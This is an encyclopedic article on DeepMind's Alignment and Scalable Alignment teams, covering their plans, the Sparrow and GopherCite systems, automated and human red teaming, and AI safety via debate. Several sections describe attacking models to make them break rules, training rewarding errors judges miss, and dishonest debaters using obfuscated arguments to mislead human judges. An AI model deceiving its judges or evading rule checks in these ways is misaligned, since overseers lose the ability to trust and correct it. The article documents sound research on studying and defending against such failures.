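# DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment Teams, 2021 to 2023

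## How were the two teams organised, and what became of them?

Alignment and Scalable Alignment were research teams at DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) company that Google bought in 2014. In the early 2020s they worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Rohin Shah led Alignment and Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment. By August 2024 a single AGI Safety and Alignment team had replaced them.

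Both teams took their names from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Many researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future.

Much of the teams' work concerned large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. DeepMind's own included Gopher, with 280 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights), and Chinchilla, with 70 billion. Developers first pretrain such a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights until it predicts the next fragment well. They then tune it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the model's output, a second network called a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model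 learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. As a result, the training also rewards errors that people miss when judging the samples.

Before the two teams became known, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had taken up this problem in a 2018 research agenda built on reward modeling. For tasks that a person could not judge unaided, they proposed a recursive scheme in which AI agents trained on easier tasks help the person evaluate agents on harder ones. Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people judge AI work that is too long or too hard to check by themselves.

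### The division of labour in 2022

No published account gives a date for the start of the two-team structure. Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2014 to 2020, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. He joined DeepMind in late 2020 and later listed work that members of both teams had done since then. Irving led a safety group at OpenAI, the Reflection Team, before he came to DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. The two-team structure was in place by May 2022, when DeepMind published a hiring post for both teams. Two months later, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, the podcast host Daniel Filan (2022) introduced Irving as the leader of Scalable Alignment.

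Both teams belonged to a larger group, DeepMind Technical AGI Safety. In the hiring post, Alignment defined its subject as failures of "intent alignment", in which an AI system "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers". Scalable Alignment wanted to make highly capable systems do what people want "even when it is difficult for humans to know what that is". It was concerned with subtle biases, factual errors and deceptive behaviour that would normally go unnoticed. Its definition therefore also covered flaws that reviewers couldn't spot and the model itself didn't know about.

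DeepMind said that, "very roughly", Alignment would generate approaches and Scalable Alignment would make them scale. Alignment therefore ran many small projects at once, while Scalable Alignment ran fewer, more focused ones and tried the most promising approaches on the strongest models available. Alignment used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique could plausibly scale, which let its members move faster but gave them "less useful feedback from reality".

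Members of Alignment had a good deal of freedom. To start a project, a researcher had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and then convince enough colleagues to join. Every project needed a theory of change, an explanation of how the work would reduce existential risk, to guard against conceptual projects that were interesting but never connected to that risk. In May 2022 the team's projects included comparing ways to break the alignment problem into parts, demonstrating systems that learn the wrong goal, and studying grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to perform well on new examples long after mastering its training examples. DeepMind described the team as people with "very different research agendas" whom one would not normally expect to work together.

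Shah wrote in 2022 that one could talk about the agendas of particular people on DeepMind's safety teams, but that there was no single "unified agenda". A colleague estimated that the two teams together had about 20 to 25 full-time staff, not counting those who worked on AGI strategy and governance.

Scalable Alignment had a more connected plan. It started from the usual method of pretraining a model and then tuning it on human judgements, and its members saw several ways this could fail. Human judges could overlook errors or reason badly. A system could also give an acceptable answer for hidden reasons, or behave well in training but badly in situations training did not cover. The team therefore wanted AI systems to give explanations of their behaviour that matched their true reasoning, cite evidence, and argue against themselves when wrong. It also planned red teaming, a search for inputs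 that make a model misbehave.

The team treated these measures as one programme because each has a gap that another fills. An explanation with no tie to the system's real reasoning may be a rationalisation composed after the decision. An unaided human reader could make little use of a complete record of that reasoning, which DeepMind's researchers thought might run to terabytes even after compression. Even with good explanations and visible reasoning, failures too rare to turn up in normal use will go unnoticed, so red teaming is needed to find them. Red teaming in turn depends on someone judging soundly which results count as failures. The team summed up its approach as making AI critique itself. Its leading example was debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who wins.

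People were central to Scalable Alignment's experiments. In a separate advert, *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, DeepMind explained that the uncertainties "are about humans, not just ML" (machine learning). The team therefore recruited cognitive scientists to design experiments with human participants, and did not require them to have machine learning experience. It worked closely with the groups that pretrained DeepMind's language models and with colleagues in ethics and governance. Alignment relied more on persuasion inside the company, and ran a two-hour workshop that more than 100 people attended. All the jobs were in London. When readers complained that this excluded most potential applicants, a team member agreed that it lost the teams talent, but said that working in person had benefits and that the policy covered all of DeepMind.

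### Components and enablers

In 2023 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the Alignment team, presented a fuller plan on the team's behalf at a seminar of SERI MATS, a programme that trains people in alignment research. DeepMind had not officially endorsed the plan. It assumed that AGI would probably come from scaled-up versions of existing models tuned with RLHF, with only a few more fundamental innovations.

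Krakovna pictured training as a path through a space of possible models. Some regions contain highly competent models that cause catastrophic harm, and others contain equally competent models that do not. She suggested that the path ends in a harmful region by default. The team hoped to identify a key point along the path, such as one where training rewarded deception, and apply a technique there to turn the path towards a safe region.

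Krakovna divided the work into "components", the elements of an aligned system, and "enablers", which make it easier to get the components right by detecting models with dangerous properties. Some components, including scalable oversight and process-based feedback, concerned the quality of the training signal. Scalable oversight covered both debate and the dialogue agent Sparrow. In process-based feedback, people evaluate how a system works as well as what it produces. Other components, including red teaming and the mitigation of goal misgeneralization, concerned what a model does outside its training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations although the training feedback was correct.

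Most of the enablers were ways to look for problems in models. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations to work out how it produces its outputs, might reveal misaligned reasoning. Cross-examination, which checks whether a system's answers are consistent, might also reveal it. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do severe harm if misused or misaligned, and Krakovna grouped them with research on predicting sudden changes in what models can do.

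| Team | Leader | Main projects in Krakovna's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment | Geoffrey Irving | Sparrow, process-based feedback, red teaming |
| Alignment | Rohin Shah | Capability evaluations (led by Mary Phuong), mechanistic interpretability (Vladimir Mikulik), goal misgeneralization (Shah), causal models of agents and their incentives (Tom Everitt), outreach within DeepMind (Krakovna) |
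| Strategy and Governance | Allan Dafoe | Capability evaluations, outreach within DeepMind and to institutions |

According to Krakovna, Scalable Alignment worked mostly on components, while Alignment and the Strategy and Governance team worked mostly on enablers. The division of work in May 2022 had been quite different, with Alignment meant to invent approaches and Scalable Alignment to scale them up. A good part of Alignment's effort now went into finding out whether a given model was dangerous.

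DeepMind's and OpenAI's plans both relied on scalable oversight built on RLHF. The DeepMind team was less confident that the components would work by default, so it relied more on interpretability and capability evaluations. OpenAI also intended to use AI tools to do much of the alignment research. This was a smaller part of DeepMind's plan, and the team mostly expected outside researchers or the groups building more capable models to produce such tools.

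The plan rested on some stated hopes. One was that the techniques would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they would act earlier, while training could still produce either an aligned or a misaligned model. Another was that developers have the advantage during training, since they can restart it, choose exactly what data the model sees and inspect its internals. A reader pointed out that the model also has an advantage, because it needs to "win" only once.

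Another reader liked the plan but found it vague in places, and said "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem statement than research. This is a fair criticism of the outline, which named that goal but gave no method for reaching it. Krakovna later changed the title of the slides because some readers thought they contained everything the team had to say about its plan. She described them as a high-level outline, shared in the interest of "partial communication rather than no communication".

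### From two teams to one

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The Verge Today reported in *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would lead the new Google DeepMind, with Jeff Dean as chief scientist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would speed up the company's progress in AI. A participant in the online discussion *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* wondered whether it would leave DeepMind's safety team "neutered or siloed". Scalable Alignment still existed under that name in February 2024, so the merger did not immediately end the two-team structure.

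By then its leader, Irving, was leaving DeepMind. On 5 February 2024, Ian Hogarth announced in *Third progress report* that Irving would become a research director at the UK AI Safety Institute, the government body Hogarth chaired. No public account gives Irving's last day at DeepMind, but UKTN still described him as a safety researcher there on the day of the announcement (*AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024). He started at the institute in April.

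In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing technique had important milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it with confidence. He also thought technical work close to policy was even more understaffed than technical safety work in general, and all but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. He had a more personal reason for leaving, too. Safety research inside an AI company also speeds up AI progress, he wrote, and although he believed the benefits often outweighed this, he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

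In February 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google DeepMind had formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a computer scientist who would split her time between the company and her laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It would include a new team for AGI safety, working alongside the existing Scalable Alignment team in London. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) presented the organisation as a rival to OpenAI's Superalignment division. In April Google moved other staff, the Responsible AI teams from its research division, into Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*).

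The merged group had stopped using the old names by August 2024, when Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that since their last update "we've evolved into the AGI Safety & Alignment team". They gave no date for the change, but if TechCrunch's description was up to date, it happened between February and August. The new team had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment had subteams for mechanistic interpretability, other subjects, and scalable oversight, previously Scalable Alignment's central problem. Frontier Safety ran the dangerous capability evaluations and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for deciding when a model's abilities call for extra precautions.

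Dragan, Shah, Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor. Dragan's larger organisation also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for Google's current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which studied how to align AI with people whose values differ.

Shah and colleagues reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, or about 90% in total. When asked for a headcount, a team member replied that anything from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries, and that the growth figures used one "specific but arbitrary" way of drawing them. Growth of 90% from the 20 to 25 people of 2022 would give 38 to 48, which falls within that range. The comparison is rough because the 2022 count left out strategy and governance staff, and the 2024 team had Dafoe among its leaders.

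### The position in 2026

An exchange from 2024 shows how far the team's priorities have since moved. A reader argued that practical defences for present-day models should be the team's "bread and butter". A team member replied that most of the work needed to make current products safe had little to do with misalignment, and that the team's research would slow by around a factor of ten if it did only this work. He wanted to do some of it, but not as the main activity "while models are still not that capable".

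By the team's next major update, two years later, the models were far more capable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described the team, now abbreviated to ASAT, as "fully in the midgame" and more concerned with getting its methods into production. The team still called itself the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had previously favoured conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence and avoided Gemini's immediate priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks.

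A newer area called Deep Alignment reverses that policy. Its researchers choose projects whose results should carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar argued that progress on current models should transfer to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They added that early choices may shape how later systems turn out, and that near-future Gemini models might drive AI research, in which case those are the models to align. Their argument depends on the similarity between current and future systems more than their confident tone suggests. If future systems differ sharply from today's, the older worry that current models are poor analogies for them applies again.

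The team's work also reflects the change. Its interpretability researchers helped add probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to Gemini's defences against misuse. Others worked with Google's security staff to monitor the AI agents that the company uses internally. Frontier Safety, which made up half of the team in 2024, has spread across what Shah and Farquhar called "a huge number of teams across Google". Shah had told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he thought carrying out safety measures amid an AI company's competing constraints was harder than working out which measures to take.

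The company around the team was also changing. In August 2026 Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Hassabis would step down as chief executive and become chairman. The same month Google decided to move a separate AI responsibility unit of about 90 people into its lobbying and public policy division. Staff told managers that this would weaken their independence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). In September Josh Engels left the AGI safety team and warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, Hindustan Times reported in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Another DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, resigned, warning that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, according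 to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026).

Irving had meanwhile become chief scientist of the UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute. He said in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, that the current safety methods might all fail for the same basic reason, and that confidence in them would require stronger advances. In June 2026 he left to help found a nonprofit to look for such advances. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, had launched the organisation, then called Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that two weeks later the founders discovered that a friend had recently given the same name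 to a software verification company, so they renamed theirs Resolution.

Irving is Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, and some of its researchers work from London and Melbourne. Its only backer at the start was the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which awarded it a $160 million grant. The base sum is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The founders said in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that they would use the money to speed up alignment theory with AI, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

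## How did Sparrow work, and how well did it follow its rules?

Sparrow was a research chatbot that DeepMind described in a September 2022 paper. DeepMind trained it to answer factual questions in conversation, show web evidence for its answers and follow a list of written rules. The company had tried citing evidence and automated red teaming separately in two papers earlier that year. Irving co-wrote all three papers.

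### GopherCite and automated red teaming

Language models often give false answers in confident prose, so readers have to check every claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a version of Gopher meant to make checking easier by backing each answer with a quotation from a web page. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search, took in the pages that came back, and produced a claim, a page title and a passage from that page. The software allowed only exact quotations, so the model could pick a misleading passage but couldn't invent one.

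Paid raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and "supported" if its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict these choices. They used this model for reinforcement learning and for reranking, in which the system generates many answers and shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

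On 115 short factual questions, raters found 80% of the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported, compared with 83.5% of reference answers collected from people. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum that needed longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. Much of its performance came from reranking. The version that reached 80% on the short questions by choosing among 64 answers scored only 50% when it had to give its first one. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low. Declining about 30% of the questions raised its scores to over 90% on the short questions and over 80% on those needing longer explanations.

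But a supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit false answers, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attributed this partly to the requirement to quote a source, since a truthful model has nothing to quote if no web page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. The quotation also may not be the reason the model gave its answer, so GopherCite did not achieve Scalable Alignment's aim of explanations that match a system's true reasoning.

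In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to look for another's failures. Earlier testers had mostly written questions by hand, which limited how many they could try. In the automated method, one model generates questions, the chatbot being tested replies, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flags the harmful replies.

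The researchers tested a chatbot version of Gopher with 500,000 generated questions, and it gave 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then used reinforcement learning to train the question-generating model to provoke offensive replies. This raised the rate above 40% but made the questions much less varied. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because the model kept generating questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

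The method also found problems other than offensive language. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data in 1,709 replies, and in others it gave out real telephone numbers, including a suicide hotline's, in the wrong context. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 did not appear in an earlier set of conversations by human testers. Perez and colleagues nevertheless recommended using automated testing alongside human testers, because the classifier can be biased or inaccurate and the method misses any harm the classifier fails to recognise.

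### Rules, raters and evidence

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built Sparrow from Chinchilla (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They first gave Chinchilla a prompt, a hand-written text showing a well-behaved assistant in conversation. This prompted model was both their starting point and the baseline they compared Sparrow against.

The researchers wanted an agent that was helpful, correct and harmless. Those goals were too broad for raters to apply consistently, so the team split them into 23 short rules in plain language. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Others told the agent not to offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. The prompted model seldom produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to learn from. They drew on published research about harmful language instead,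 and asked an in-house legal expert about the rules on legal, financial and medical advice. They wrote that the list would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

Raters had two tasks. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies. In the second, called adversarial probing, they were given one rule, tried to get the agent to break it, and then judged whether they had succeeded. Focusing on a single rule led them to test for problems they might not otherwise have thought of, such as the agent giving financial advice.

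Each task supplied the data for a separate reward model. The preference model scores a reply higher the more likely raters are to choose it over the alternatives. The rule model takes a conversation and one rule and estimates the probability that the agent broke that rule. Because the rule is part of its input, a single model can check all 23 rules.

To find evidence, Sparrow wrote a search query. The software sent it to Google and returned a fragment of up to about 500 characters from a web page. Raters saw the fragment beside the reply. They usually chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so their choices also trained the preference model on when evidence was useful.

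### Choosing among eight replies

Sparrow generated eight candidates for each reply. Four used no evidence. For the other four, it wrote two search queries and based one reply on each of two results per query. It then gave every candidate a combined score:

score = [e^P / (e^P + e^A)] × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the candidate's preference score, and A is the average preference score on a set of test data. The fraction in brackets is 0.5 for a reply with an average score and approaches 1 as the score rises. Each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. The second part of the formula is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one low value reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

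Suppose there are only two rules. A reply that scores 1 above average has a preference factor of 0.73. If its rule scores are 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, and the combined score is about 0.44. An average reply has a preference factor of 0.5, so with two rule scores of 0.95 its combined score is 0.475. Sparrow therefore shows the second reply, which is less preferred but safer. With an ordinary average of the rule scores, the two replies would have tied.

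The more rules the formula includes, the less a low score on one of them reduces the combined score. If the more popular reply scored 0.95 on 22 rules and 0.4 on the remaining one, its combined score would be about 0.67, easily beating the average reply. Even if the rule model gave it only a 1% chance of following that last rule, it would still win with 0.57.

Reranking takes more computation for every reply, since the system has to generate and score eight candidates. So the researchers also used reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation during training but adds none afterwards. They began with a version of Chinchilla tuned on replies that raters had preferred and that broke no rules. Training conversations started from a dataset of questions, conversations with human raters, or hostile questions that another copy of Chinchilla had generated using Perez and colleagues' method.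 Sparrow then continued the conversation by self-play, writing the user's lines as well as its own, for up to 12 statements. The reward for its own replies combined the preference score with the average rule score. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept it from repeating one high-scoring reply.

When the researchers trained a version on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much more than the prompted model's, but it also broke more rules. Adding either the hostile questions or the rule model's scores reduced the violations, and adding both reduced them most.

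### How well it worked

When paid raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, and the prompted model broke most of them far more often. Because the 8% is a rate per conversation, a persistent attacker with many attempts could expect to succeed eventually.

The researchers also looked at the turns that raters said called for facts. In 78% of them, Sparrow gave evidence with an answer that raters found both plausible and supported by that evidence. A prompted model that had to search every time did so in 61%, and other versions came closer to Sparrow's score.

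| Version | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Prompted model, always searches | 61% |
| Prompted model, can choose whether to search | 70% |
| Prompted model with reranking of eight replies | 71% |
| Model tuned on good replies, with reranking | 76% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, with reranking) | 78% |

Just over half of the 17-point gain over the first baseline therefore required no further training of the language model. The last step, from 76% to 78%, is within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning did more to help Sparrow follow the rules than to help it find good evidence.

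Sparrow also agreed with raters about whether to show evidence in around 90% of 631 turns. In a smaller check, some of the researchers fact-checked 100 of its conversations and rated about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. They rated 63% fully true, compared with 44% for the prompted model without search. The raters in these conversations had asked ordinary questions, and Glaese and colleagues acknowledged that anyone looking for errors would find them easily.

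The researchers tested the value of specific rules separately. Raters judged whether the agent had broken any specific harm rule in a set of conversations, and whether it had broken one general rule against harmful statements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.53 for the specific rules and 0.37 for the general one. Specific rules clearly improved agreement, but 0.53 still means a good deal of disagreement in the data used to train the rule model.

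A classifier that used specific rules also detected violations better than a general safety classifier. The rule model had an AUC of 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77, although both learned from the same few hundred conversations. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen conversation with a violation than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. With half the training data, the rule model still reached 0.81. Needing less data helps because collecting it exposes raters to unpleasant material. The two classifiers also used different training methods, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

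### Where it failed

Sparrow did no better than the baselines on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggested three reasons. Sparrow often found web pages, including forum posts, that seemed to support replies that broke the rules. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. And many of the people who chose the best replies had never done the rule-breaking task, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing them.

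Training also made one kind of bias worse. BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some are ambiguous, meaning the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so the right response is "I don't know". The average bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. It rose in 10 of 11 categories, including age and disability, largely because the trained model was less likely to answer "I don't know".

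A rule against stereotypes could not easily have prevented this bias, because raters apply rules to one conversation at a time and the bias shows up only across many. An agent could obey the rule in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists.

Like GopherCite, Sparrow could give an answer that was supported by its source but false. It used one fragment at a time and could not judge whether the source was reliable, so its 78% measures how often the evidence supported its answers, not how often they were accurate. The researchers hoped that further dialogue, including debate between AI systems, would eventually help people catch errors they would miss with a single quotation. They also warned that the same training could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, so it matters who writes them.

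### Sparrow's rules and Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic, a rival AI company, also used RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant in 2022. According to Glaese and colleagues, Anthropic's raters worked with broad notions of helpfulness and harm, and one reward model represented all their feedback. The assistant did not use outside evidence. DeepMind and Anthropic both found that training for helpfulness conflicted with training for harmlessness.

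DeepMind's approach made failures easier to locate. Its researchers could see that Sparrow was weak on medical advice, for instance, and collect more data on that rule. They could also change a rule's weight later without asking raters to start again. But a list of rules covers only what its writers thought of. When raters probed the general harm rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. Anthropic's broader instructions could cover such unexpected harms, but gave raters less guidance about what counted as harm.

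Anthropic also had people attack its models, and released 38,961 of their attempts in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). It tested models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack successfully as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. DeepMind built Sparrow at only one size, so Sparrow's results can't show whether rule-based training improves with scale in the same way.

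### What became of Sparrow

DeepMind considered testing Sparrow outside the company but does not seem to have made a firm public commitment. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular, Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a test with a limited group of users, that year. He said the company was taking its time so it could work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. By March, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) described this possibility as a plan for wider release in 2023.

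Google had meanwhile announced a different chatbot, Bard. Fortune (2023) reported in February that it ran on LaMDA, one of Google's language models. LaMDA's developers had also asked raters about individual rules but, unlike Sparrow's developers, did not use the separate answers to reduce violations. In an interview published the same day as the Fortune report, *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), Hassabis said that Google's answer to ChatGPT might start as a beta version. According to the article, which did not mention Sparrow by name, the system should also be able to cite sources.

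AI Book Review's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis describes early responses to ChatGPT "such as Sparrow and Bard" as "shelved or off-target". Google released Bard, so "shelved" presumably refers to Sparrow. None of these accounts connects Sparrow's rules or training methods with Bard or the later Gemini models. Bard used LaMDA rather than Sparrow as its underlying model, but Google could still have reused Sparrow's ideas or data.

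## Could debate let people supervise models that know more than they do?

Sparrow's raters could check an answer against a short passage from a web page. The Scalable Alignment team expected future systems to do work that nobody could check so easily, because the systems' reasons might be hidden or too long for fallible judges to read. The team hoped a second AI system, rewarded for finding faults in the first one's work, could help the judges.

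### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two AI agents see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each agent only for winning. After training, a user can take an agent's answer without running the debate.

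"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where the user should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at Alice's objection would wrongly reject Bali. The agents follow a single line of argument, without listing everything in favour of each place, until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

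Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on a vast number of possible continuations, but one game between strong players is evidence of which opening was better, and even a novice can count the final score. For debate to work in the same way, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting. In their own small experiment, a classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

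By July 2022 Irving saw debate more broadly, telling Filan that in the most general sense it was "just the idea of having models that are critiquing themselves". He was fairly confident that future systems would do this, but less sure of the details. He now thought the judge should be able to speak, unlike in the original design, because people need to ask questions and reveal what they have misunderstood. GopherCite's quotations were meant to give debates checkable facts to end on. Irving had not yet built the full system, with long debates over several rounds, and said most of the major uncertainties remained.

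### What the theory promises

The case for debate draws on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this argument, a polynomial-time algorithm stands in for the human judge. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Without a debate, this judge can check only answers that come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues showed that with two perfect debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes.

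Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes up to one million, which is one too many. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and because the two counts have to add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge has to do some simple arithmetic and check whether that number is prime.

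Bob can win only if he knows which half contains the error, and a real debater, unlike a perfect one, may not know. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard for its opponent to check. The opponent knows the argument contains a mistake but can't find it.

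They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, an enormous number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none by choosing some number X and asserting that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which.

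Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this trick. They worried more that, in their experiments with human debaters and judges, they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they studied. A true argument can also be long and depend on every step being right, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees much the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough or robust enough for random checks to expose a problem.

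### Checking one step in a thousand

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided this problem by making the debater write out its whole argument. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the task, and can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

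Their model treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. During training, the debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people, so a real person has to answer only the judge's questions.

Suppose a model drafts a contract and defends it with a written argument of 1,000 steps, and step 640 is wrong. A person who checked ten steps at random would have a 1% chance of finding the mistake. In a debate, the opponent examines every step and names step 640. The judge looks only at that step and the material it relies on, sees the error and rules for the opponent. The judge would still check only one step if the argument had 100,000. If every step were sound, the opponent would lose whichever one it named.

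The theorem generalises this example. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their result for judges who disagree. Suppose an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent challenges this estimate, several people judge the study, and the system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

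This version works only if small changes in people's judgements have a limited effect on the final result. A number K measures that effect, and the number of judgements needed grows with K squared. A constant number of judgements can still be large. Taken literally, the published protocol would collect millions on the disputed step even when K is 1. Researchers seldom try to keep such numbers low in proofs of this kind, so this figure is a poor guide to how many judgements would be needed in practice.

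The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately and that those judgements are sound. Even then, the judge learns only whether the argument holds up, not whether it was the model's real reason for its answer. Barnes and Christiano had noted that an honest debater may have to argue for its conclusion differently from how it reached it, because it must spell out what it knew by intuition.

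Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged a larger gap, which is that their results cover only work a person could have verified by reading the entire record. Very capable systems might do work that has no record of manageable length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form an AI system can check but far too long to write out in a form people can check.

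### Prover-estimator debate and the theory of 2026

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting a claim into parts, but no longer requires the opponent to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The last round is decided by human judgement. Alice gains when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and gains more when the error is larger.

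Suppose Alice makes five claims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim an 80% chance of being true but still maintains that the argument as a whole fails. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about 4 points. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't benefit from hiding it.

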